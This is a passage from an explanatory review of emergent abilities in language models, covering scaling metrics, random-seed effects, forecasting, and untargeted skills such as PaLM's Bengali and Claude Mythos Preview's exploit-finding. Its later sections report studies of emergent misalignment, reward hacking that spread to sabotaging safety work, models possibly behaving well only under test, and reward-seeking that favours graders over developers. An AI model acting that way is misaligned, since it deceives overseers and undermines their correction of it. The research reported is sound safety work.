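The argument that the metric creates sudden abilities is strongest against the claim that small models lack those abilities entirely. On two kinds of arithmetic, small GPT-3 models that seemed to have no ability turned out to have a little. How much this matters depends on whether someone can check the answers. A model that solves 0.24% of problems is useless as a calculator. But with an automatic checker and 1,000 independent attempts at a problem of typical difficulty, it would find the answer about 91% of the time. Base models can similarly catch up with their trained versions over many attempts.

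The argument that the metric creates sudden jumps works well where the answer is a fixed string and progress on each token is smooth. It works less well for the phonetic task, whose loss also bends, and for multiple-choice tests that jump under several metrics. Wei also reasonably points out that a curve that looks smooth up close can stay flat over a wide range of model sizes and then start to climb, and that this change is worth explaining.

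The argument does least to resolve unpredictability. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that performance improved smoothly behind some of the jumps, but they did this after the large models already existed and did not use small models to forecast an unseen large one. Wei replied that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores, and that a metric able to do so would be very significant. His own group had not been able to predict from its loss measurements when accuracy would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in one sense, because Schaeffer's paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance when or under which metrics a jump will occur.

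The same three researchers and several co-workers then studied this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely a model's performance followed the computing power used to train it.

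The probability that a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it might have written, correlated closely with computing power. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Comparing the correct answer only with the other options lowered that share to about 40%. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

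Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it divides the remaining 0.6 equally among the other three, but wrongly if it gives all 0.6 to one of them. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question, and the errors in these predictions do not cancel out when researchers average over many questions. Probabilities for right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, which might make such predictions possible, but for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

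A later study by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues weakens part of the 2023 paper. The 2023 paper found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, and it described progress under such metrics as predictable. The later study found that the Brier score did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. Scores can rise smoothly across existing models and still be hard to predict for the next one.

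Exact-match tasks look more promising. If the answer has a known length and small models succeed occasionally, testers can measure those rare successes and extend the trend. This can take a lot of sampling, since a model with a 0.6 probability of getting each token right solves only about one 20-token problem in 27,000. Berti and colleagues describe several later forecasting methods. One, PASSUNTIL, keeps sampling answers until one passes, which makes very low success rates measurable.

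Open-ended work is harder to forecast. A theorem can have many correct proofs, so there is no single correct string to measure per-token accuracy against. One could instead measure how reliably a model carries out each step, but Windows on Theory points out that people often don't know how to divide a task into simple steps until they have solved it. Someone could predict a new model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it could do that were beyond a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Slides from Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group (2026) also question whether the abilities people care about depend smoothly on the probability of each token.

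Whether these abilities appear suddenly is still disputed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) introduces them as appearing suddenly, then describes that as contested. The claim about prediction matters most for safety. Schaeffer and colleagues note that emergent abilities worry researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning. Suppose a harmful task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. Testers who check only whether it completes the task will almost certainly see only failures. If the next model gets each step right 97% of the time, it will complete the task more than half the time. Testers could have predicted this only if they had known the steps and measured each one separately.

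## Evidence of sudden change that does not depend on the metric

A scaling curve usually shows one trained model at each size, because training a large model is too expensive to repeat. But two models can end up with different abilities even if they differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. A jump between two sizes may therefore be partly due to chance, and a smoother metric won't necessarily remove the jump.

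### Models that either learn a skill or don't

Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured the role of chance in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026) by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from hundreds of random seeds. They trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They also trained 250 models of each size to write out counting sequences, then tested them on longer ones.

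At many sizes, the models split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. In the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain size. But the share of models that succeeded and the average score of those models mostly rose gradually.

Two research teams could therefore draw opposite curves from the same process. Suppose that a model scores 5% if it fails to learn a skill, and that larger models are steadily more likely to learn it and steadily better at it when they do:

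| Relative size | Chance of learning the skill | Score if learned | Average over many models | Team A's model | Team B's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 23% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 33% | 5% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 70% | 44% | 70% | 70% |
| 8 | 80% | 80% | 65% | 80% | 80% |

Each team trains one model per size. Team A reports an ability that appears suddenly, while Team B reports steady progress. Team A's pattern of failures and successes has a 14% chance of occurring and Team B's has a 10% chance, so neither result is unusual. If a team's largest model happened to fail, the team might report that the ability disappears as models get larger.

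To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the model's loss on the token it predicted worst. This measure has no cut-off between right and wrong, yet the models still formed two groups.

Size had one abrupt effect. No model with fewer than three layers could add the longer numbers, but some with three layers could. One-layer models never managed the longer counting sequences, however wide they were, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. These skills therefore seem to require a minimum size, but it can be well below the size at which most models succeed.

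The counting task also suggests why some abilities get worse with size before they improve, a pattern that Wei used against the metric argument. As the networks became wider, their chance of success fell and then rose, which made average accuracy do the same. The networks that succeeded kept getting better as width increased.

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained base model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last layers with random values and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU's multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture.

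When MMLU made up 5% of the training text, most versions scored close to zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some still scored close to zero, while others reached 25%, the score expected from guessing, or better. Above 20%, every version scored around 25% or more. The loss on MMLU questions also fell into separate groups, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001), but the loss on the training text formed a single smooth peak.

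This is weaker evidence than the addition results. Versions of a model that share most of their original training are not independent, and a "success" could mean only that the model had learned to reply with one of the options. That is a real change in behaviour, but a much smaller one than suddenly understanding law or chemistry.

In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule for English moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The other rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Six-layer models were more consistent, with most scoring 100% and some scoring zero.

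### Facts that a model ignores until it is large enough

Thresholds can also have causes other than chance. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They mixed these biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture.

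When biographies made up a fixed share of the training text, small models memorised almost none of the facts in them, but models past a certain size recalled more than 60%. Recall also jumped when the share of biographies passed a threshold. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of its training text, and 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 20% biographies still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

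The thresholds also appeared in the models' loss, so exact-match scoring did not create them. Gu and colleagues attribute them to competition for limited capacity. Suppose that each unit of capacity used for biographies lowers the total loss by 2, while successive units used for web text lower it by 10, 6, 3 and 1. With three units, the loss is lowest if all of them are used for web text. A fourth unit lowers the loss more if it is used for biographies, as does every later unit until the model has stored all the biographies.

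In their mathematical version, a model has capacity M and spends m of it on web text. Biographies make up a share r of the data, and each fact appears with frequency p within them. The loss on web text falls as a power of m, with positive constants A and α, so apart from a constant the total loss is

$$(1-r)\,A\,m^{-\alpha} - r\,p\,(M-m)$$

as long as the model still has biographies left to learn. This is lowest at

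$$m^* = \left(\frac{(1-r)\,A\,\alpha}{r\,p}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

An ideal model with less capacity than m\* learns no biographies. At m\*, the number learned bends sharply upward rather than jumping, because a model just past that threshold has room for only a few.

The theory also implies that as model size M grows, the frequency at which a fact must appear in the training data for the model to learn it falls in proportion to 1/M^(α + 1). Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15 in their experiment. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. They found a roughly similar pattern in the public Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears.

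A model can therefore learn more from less data. A 410-million-parameter model memorised almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. Removing half of the biographies while keeping their total share of the text the same made each remaining one appear twice as often, and the model's accuracy rose to 37%. When only three eighths were removed, accuracy was nearly zero.

The biographies were unusually uniform. Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to be less visible in collections that mix easy and difficult material, because each piece of knowledge may have its own threshold. But they found the same pattern in a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope between two points. These results show that an ability can appear abruptly and still be predictable.

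### Thresholds and reorganisations during training

A model's loss also falls as it trains, so researchers can look for thresholds within a single training run. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* describes more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same text and tested on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of size.

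Scores on eight of the tests improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the GSM8K word problems, and a Chinese counterpart of each), scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, which are multiple-choice, the probability that models assigned to the correct option also stayed flat and then rose.

The Brier score, where lower is better, improved both before and after the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. If it gives each of four options a probability of 25%, it scores 0.75. If it instead gives 70% to an option picked at random and 10% to each of the others, it averages 1.02. A model that is still guessing but becomes less overconfident will therefore improve steadily until it reaches 0.75. On both tests, the models got below 0.75 only after crossing the threshold. So a Brier curve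 can be smooth even if knowledge appears only at a threshold, although nobody has shown that this explains the smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA.

It is less clear what the models learned at the threshold. On MMLU it may have been partly the multiple-choice format, as in the Qwen experiment. The word problems aren't multiple-choice, but they were scored by exact match, so the metric argument still applies to them. The figure of 2.2 also holds only for this training text and this way of splitting it into tokens. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

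The evidence of a change inside the network is clearer. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before the change, the models gained less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) from using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Afterwards they gained about 0.4 nats, which is enough to make a correct token about 1.5 times as probable.

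The behaviour changed, on a continuous measure, at about the same time as induction heads formed. Induction heads are a mechanism in which parts of two layers work together. When a token appears again, the mechanism finds the first occurrence and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. For example, after "Gracie Howell" has appeared once in a text, an induction head raises the probability of "Howell" the next time "Gracie" appears.

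Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a similar change in a model with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. Several measures of its output, including average word length and the number of correctly spelled words, shifted together early in training, when the model began to write words instead of fragments. The standard loss curves showed nothing unusual at that point. This is suggestive, but it comes from a single tiny model, and the measures describe the text it wrote, not its internal activity.

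### Why thousands of public models show gradual curves

The largest survey provides evidence against sudden change. In a 2025 study that Berti and colleagues summarise, Kun Sun and Rong Wang analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a website that ran the same tests on thousands of public models. They fitted a smooth curve relating model size to the score on each test, using 1,186 models for six tests and 4,569 for six harder ones.

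All twelve curves rose and fell gradually, with no sharp transitions. Larger models did not reliably perform better above about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones. Sun and Wang call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities" and argue that the evidence for sudden jumps comes from a handful of famous models that may not be typical.

But combining different models can hide jumps. Suppose that four families of models each jump from 25% to 65% on a test, one at 2 billion parameters and the others at 5, 10 and 20 billion. The average across families then rises from 25% to 65% in four steps of ten points, and a smoothing method turns those steps into a slope. Sun and Wang's method allowed for differences between architectures by moving each family's whole curve up or down, which doesn't line up jumps that happen at different sizes.

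Model families differ in this way because they train on different amounts and kinds of text. For instance, LLaMA-13B outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. Averaging also hides jumps that depend on the random seed, as the addition experiment and the two teams' example show.

The models on the leaderboard were not ideal for finding jumps either. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), an earlier analysis of the 1,186 models, classified 63% of them as "fine-tune", meaning that someone had trained an existing model further. Only about 2% had between 35 and 80 billion parameters, whereas many of the best-known jumps involved models with more than 100 billion.

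Some scores on the later leaderboard also look wrong. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) lists Qwen2-72B at 38% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test and its successor, Qwen2.5-72B, at 1%. The drop is more likely to come from the automatic grader failing to recognise the format of the newer model's answers than from a real loss of mathematical ability.

Sun and Wang's study is therefore good evidence that there is no single size at which models in general acquire an ability, but much weaker evidence against a jump within one model family, which is what Wei and colleagues reported.

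### Looking for a simpler mechanism

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can show that an ability is emergent. In the study of complex systems, they argue, emergence requires a simpler description that works without the lower-level details. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without tracking individual molecules. Similarly, a language model's ability would be emergent only if a few internal variables could explain and predict the behaviour without reference to individual parameters.

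They list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold in cases of emergence:

- Adding more components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system reorganises rapidly at a critical point, as water does when it freezes.
- The system forms a compressed representation and makes use of it.
- It finds a new set of building blocks for representing what it has learned.
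- Abilities from one task carry over to different ones.

A sudden jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. It isn't sufficient because nobody would call a computer program emergent just for starting to work only when someone added its last loop.

Krakauer and colleagues set a higher standard of evidence for language models than for water because the complexity comes from different sources. Water molecules are simple and alike, so any structure they form together is new. But training adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit text that is already full of structure, so an impressive answer may only reflect the structure in that text. Researchers therefore have to examine the model's internal workings.

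One of their best candidates is OthelloGPT, a model that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Although nobody had shown the model a board, researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of one. This case is still uncertain, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the model uses it to choose moves.

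Berti and colleagues adopt this standard in their survey. For a given ability, they ask whether a simple internal circuit tracks it, whether changing the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit explains the behaviour well enough that one can ignore the individual parameters. Researchers have begun to provide such evidence for a few abilities, but most of the 137 on Wei's list remain untested.

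Krakauer and colleagues' definition is far stricter than McKenzie's, under which nearly everything a language model can do is emergent. Almost nothing a language model does meets the stricter definition yet, though induction heads may come close, since a short description of what they do predicts much of the behaviour.

The stricter standard is useful for understanding models but is a poor guide to how capable or dangerous they are, because a model could solve a hard problem with thousands of unrelated tricks and no simple mechanism. Krakauer and colleagues accept that language models may exceed people at many tasks, as calculators have long done at arithmetic. They reserve the term "emergent intelligence" for solving many problems by reusing a few compact ideas, and they think nobody has shown this in language models.

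### Forecasting what the next model can do

If an ability appears at a known loss, developers can estimate the size at which a model will acquire it. With the amount of training text fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where L∞ is the lowest loss that any size could reach and N₀ and α are constants. Say the lowest possible loss is 1.8, α is 0.3, and a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.4. A model would need about 3.9 billion parameters to reach 2.2.

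The threshold is hard to find before any model has crossed it. A small model can sometimes cross it if it trains for long enough. In the study that found the threshold at a loss of 2.2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters crossed it at the same loss as one with 32 billion. Developers can't use a small model to find the threshold if it can't reach the necessary loss, and the threshold may move if they change the training data.

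Fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of a task, offers another early warning. A 2024 study by Snell and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues discuss, found that fine-tuning can make an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. If a small model learns a task easily from a few examples, a larger one may well learn it from ordinary text. But the method requires examples of the task, and success doesn't show how much larger the next model must be to do the task without them.

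Other methods aim to detect progress that an overall score hides. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) found that opposite trends on easy and hard questions can cancel out. Suppose that, as models grow, accuracy on easy questions goes from 30% to 40% and back to 30%, while accuracy on hard ones goes from 20% to 10% and back to 20%. With equal numbers of each, the overall score stays at 25%. In their study, overall performance rose sharply when accuracy on the easy questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo use the separate trends to predict where this rise will begin and how well larger models will perform. Berti and colleagues also list methods that use related "proxy" tasks on which small models already make progress.

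Gu and colleagues' formula can predict which facts a larger model will learn, but only if we know how often each fact appears in the training data. For most abilities, nobody knows the equivalent number. Gu and colleagues also warn that testing small models on a narrow subject may show little or nothing about how larger ones will do, because the small models may have used none of their capacity on it.

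If one in ten random seeds would produce a model with a dangerous skill at a given size, a developer who trains and tests a single model has a 90% chance of missing it. Training 20 models would reveal the skill 88% of the time, but nobody can afford that for large models. Zhao and colleagues conclude that forecasters need to predict both the chance that a model learns a skill and how well it performs if it does.

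Most of these methods also predict the abilities of the base model rather than the finished product. According to the study of loss thresholds, training a model to follow instructions can raise its scores on MMLU and GSM8K, two of the tests that showed a threshold. A developer could therefore predict a base model's abilities correctly and still be surprised by what it can do after post-training.

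## Abilities and traits that training did not target

Judged against the aims of its training, a model learns more than it was programmed to do when it acquires something its developers never set out to teach. Such an ability can be called untargeted because it was missing from the developers' aims, from the reward or from the data. OpenAI did not want InstructGPT to hedge habitually, but the reward model gave hedged answers higher scores. InstructGPT also follows requests in French, which were almost absent from the human comparisons, but GPT-3 had already learned French from its original training text.

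Untargeted skills (things a model can do) and untargeted dispositions (things it tends to do) require different evidence. To show that training created a skill, researchers have to show that the model couldn't do the task before. To show that training changed a disposition, they only have to show that the behaviour became more or less frequent, since almost any base model can write a rude or deceptive answer.

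### Google's PaLM and Bengali

In 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google AI program had adapted on its own to prompts "in the language of Bangladesh, which it was not trained to know" (Rev, *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*). A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM.

PaLM's training data did contain Bengali. According to BuzzFeed News, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell pointed out that Bengali made up 0.026% of the data listed in Google's paper on PaLM. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so that share would be about 200 million tokens. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said that PaLM had been trained to complete sentences in many languages but not to translate or answer questions, and he called these abilities emergent. Berti and colleagues note that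 people often use the word for any ability that develops implicitly while a model learns to predict text.

That defence concerns Google's aims, but the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made a stronger claim about the data. In 2022 he told a conference that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English." Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, checked the training data with automatic tools. They found 826,933 passages in Bengali and another 64,012 that mixed Bengali with English. They also found 43,046 sentence pairs that the tools identified as translations of each other.

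The tools make mistakes, so Briakou and colleagues tested some of the French pairs by training a separate translation system on them. It scored 37.3 BLEU, while a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset scored 38.1. They did not repeat this test for Bengali, but the 43,046 Bengali pairs are very unlikely to all be errors.

Researchers often ask a model to translate by writing a label such as "French:" where the translation should go. Some translations in the data had the same format, with "French:" introducing translations 415 times and "Bengali:" twice.

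Predicting text also rewards translation indirectly. When a document gives a sentence in English and then in Bengali, a model that can translate will predict the Bengali better. Google may never have aimed to teach PaLM to translate Bengali, but the training data contained examples of such translations.

Briakou and colleagues tested how much such examples matter by training smaller versions of PaLM with and without the passages that contained translations, which made up about 0.5% of the training examples. Removing these passages lowered the BLEU score of a model with 1 billion parameters from 12.5 to 5.1 when translating into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, but lowered the score of a model with 8 billion parameters only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model still scored 17.3 when they removed all the non-English text they could detect, although some probably remained.

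Larger models therefore seem to need fewer direct examples, which gives Google's account some support. But neither small model could translate much from less common languages such as Bengali, so the experiment can't show how much the full 540-billion-parameter PaLM relied on its Bengali examples.

### The security skills of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a more careful claim on 7 April 2026, when it announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access only to selected partners, for defensive work. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously.

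In one test, models tried to turn already repaired flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished in 6 of 10 and also completed a second simulation that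 the first version had failed to complete, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. These networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

Anyone who trains a model to write and debug software should expect it to gain some skill at attacking software, because fixing a flaw and exploiting one both require understanding how the software can go wrong. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made the model better at fixing flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

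The size of the improvement was much harder to foresee. Opus 4.6 was also a strong programmer, yet it almost never produced a working attack without help. A month earlier, Anthropic had described it as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Part of the jump may come from how long the tasks are, since a small gain on each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing them. In the 32-step simulation, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22.

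"Not explicitly trained" could mean that Anthropic did not intend to teach these skills, that no reward depended on them, or that security tasks were only a small part of the training mixture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The public internet text presumably includes a great deal about software security.

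Carlini and colleagues point out that Mythos Preview can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had discovered. This shows that the skill is real, but the training data may still have included examples of it, just as a student who solves a new equation may well have studied algebra.

Outside tests by the AI Security Institute confirm that the model is highly skilled. The individual discoveries were harder to check in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic could not safely describe them. Instead, it published digital fingerprints of some of its reports. When it releases a report, anyone can check the text against its fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic had written the report by April, but not that the report is correct.

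Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to check its claim about training. A list of the tasks used in reinforcement learning would help, and an experiment like the one on PaLM, comparing models trained with and without security material, would help more. For now, there is strong evidence that Mythos Preview has the skill, but the main evidence that nobody targeted it is Anthropic's own statement.

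### Misbehaviour that spreads from a narrow source

Dispositions can spread further from the training data than the connection between coding and security would suggest. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of misbehaviour, writing insecure code, also began to misbehave in ways that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. (Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend, and "emergent" refers here to the unexpected breadth of the effect, not to a jump with model size.)

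OpenAI researchers saw the same effect with medical advice. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe answers to health questions. Its scores fell by 0.35 and 0.30 on two health tests, but also by 0.27 to 0.46 on three tests of general good behaviour that were not about health.

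In these experiments, people chose the bad examples and trained the model to imitate them. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which the misbehaviour came from reinforcement learning. They first trained models on factual information about reward hacking, then on tasks where cheating was possible, and the models learned to cheat. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, at about the same point in training the models also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

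This is closer to what could go wrong in ordinary training, but it was partly staged because the researchers had taught the models about the cheats in advance. The timing also doesn't prove that cheating caused the rest, since many things change in a model during reinforcement learning.

Another result from the same study is better evidence of a causal link. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a version of inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell the model during training to misbehave. This reduced the wider misbehaviour that came from learning to cheat. The effect of cheating therefore seems to depend on whether the model was asked to cheat, because a model that cheats on request is following instructions rather than practising dishonesty.

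The narrow training makes models lie or give dangerous advice more often, but it doesn't need to teach them how, because they can learn that from the text they were first trained on.

### Good behaviour that spreads

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested whether good dispositions spread in the same way. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as honesty, in 12 fields. It also wrote the criteria for judging the answers. In a health conversation, for example, honesty might mean correcting an unsupported claim.

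They replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained for just as long on the usual data alone. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. They also tested the models on 53 independently developed evaluations of behaviour such as deception, reward hacking and unsafe advice. The new model did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for multiple tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

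Broad improvement was the researchers' aim, so it was untargeted only in the sense that the rewards and data did not cover these particular situations. To find out what caused it, they trained three more versions:

| What replaced 5% of the usual data | What they tested | Result compared with usual training |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations outside health and science, rewarding good behaviour | Health and mental health | Gains similar to those from the full set |
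| Health conversations only, rewarding good behaviour | 19 evaluations outside health | Better on 17, significantly worse on 1 |
| The full set of conversations, rewarding general helpfulness | 10 representative evaluations | No significant improvement |

The most striking result came from the version trained only on health conversations. Its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. The most informative control is the helpfulness version, which used the same conversations with a different reward. Exposure to conversations about difficult choices was not enough, so the reward must have made the difference.

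Some of these gains could come from the model refusing more often. The model trained on the full set refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% in everyday conversations, up from 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only the prompts that both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. That comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the prompts it excludes may be the hardest.

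The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well only during them. Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which should look less like a test. The new model did better on 14 of those 16, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. Either its behaviour improved less in ordinary use or it had less room to improve there.

Some skills improved too. The model's score on a test of realistic software engineering rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude only that better behaviour did not reduce the model's abilities, but the rise makes the other results harder to interpret, because a more capable model may give fewer false answers without being more honest.

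### Why narrow training might have broad effects

The usual explanation is that many tasks share some of the same internal features, so training that changes those features for one task affects the others. Suppose that the log-odds of misbehaving on task i are the sum of a general tendency g and a tendency specific to that task:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{misbehave on task } i)}{1 - P(\text{misbehave on task } i)} = g + s_i$$

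The sum starts at −4 for every task, so the model misbehaves about 2% of the time. Fine-tuning on one task raises that task's sum to 2, so the model misbehaves on it 88% of the time. Since g and s have the same effect on the trained task, each training step changes them equally, and each rises by 3. The rise in g also raises the sum for every other task to −1, so the model misbehaves 27% of the time on tasks it wasn't fine-tuned on.

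Training on varied tasks improves untrained tasks even more. If the model trains on 12 tasks at once, all of them raise the shared g but only one raises each s, so g rises 12 times as much as any s. By the time the trained tasks reach 88%, the untrained ones are at about 82%. The same arithmetic applies to good behaviour. It also suggests why inoculation prompting helps. A model that has been told to cheat is already likely to cheat, so training changes it less.

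Real models have many more features than this, but there is evidence that some features are general. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Miles Wang and colleagues found directions in a model's internal activity that corresponded to toxic characters, or "personas." Pushing the activity in those directions made the model misbehave on a wide range of tasks. Tom Dupré la Tour of OpenAI found that fine-tuning on bad advice suppressed features linked to explaining and giving advice, and that reactivating them improved the model's behaviour. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the features themselves.

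Anthropic's Marks, Lindsey and Olah interpret such findings using what they call the persona selection model. On this view, a base model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Rewarding the assistant for cheating would then make the character less honest in general.

Evidence that all good behaviour depends on one general feature is much weaker. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared many OpenAI models on a wide range of alignment evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107. This is more than chance would produce, but a model's rank on one evaluation is still a very weak predictor of its rank on another. Some of the correlation could come from newer models being better at most things. Several partly shared features would explain these results better than a single one.

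Training on good behaviour also seems to make that behaviour harder to undo. When Jagadeesh and colleagues told their models to act as a bad medical adviser, the average score on five health evaluations fell by 0.251 for the model with the usual training and by 0.119 for the one trained on good behaviour. The second model's scores also fell less when they fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, dropping by 0.07 to 0.16 on the three general tests. However, the comparison model in the fine-tuning experiment had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so any long course of reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

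### Learning to please the grader

Ordinary training for skill may also teach an unwanted disposition. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that models can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. They give the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

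A language model could learn to do whatever the grader will reward instead of what its users or developers want, which is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model acts the same as a well-intentioned one, so ordinary tests don't reveal the difference.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2026) describes a way to measure how much a model's choices depend on its beliefs about graders. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on matching sets of invented documents, one implying that graders prefer a certain behaviour and the other implying that they prefer the opposite. If the first copy then chooses the behaviour 70% of the time and the second chooses it 40% of the time, the 30-point gap measures this dependence. Fine-tuning also changes a model in other ways, but changes that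 affect both copies equally cancel out. Putting the information in the prompt would have been simpler, but it could have made the model suspect a test.

As a check, the researchers applied the method to models deliberately trained to reward-hack, and these were much more sensitive to what graders wanted. They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. These versions often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, both on programming tasks and on alignment tests, and generally did so more as training went on. Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can produce models that act against their developers' intentions when they believe doing so will earn more reward.

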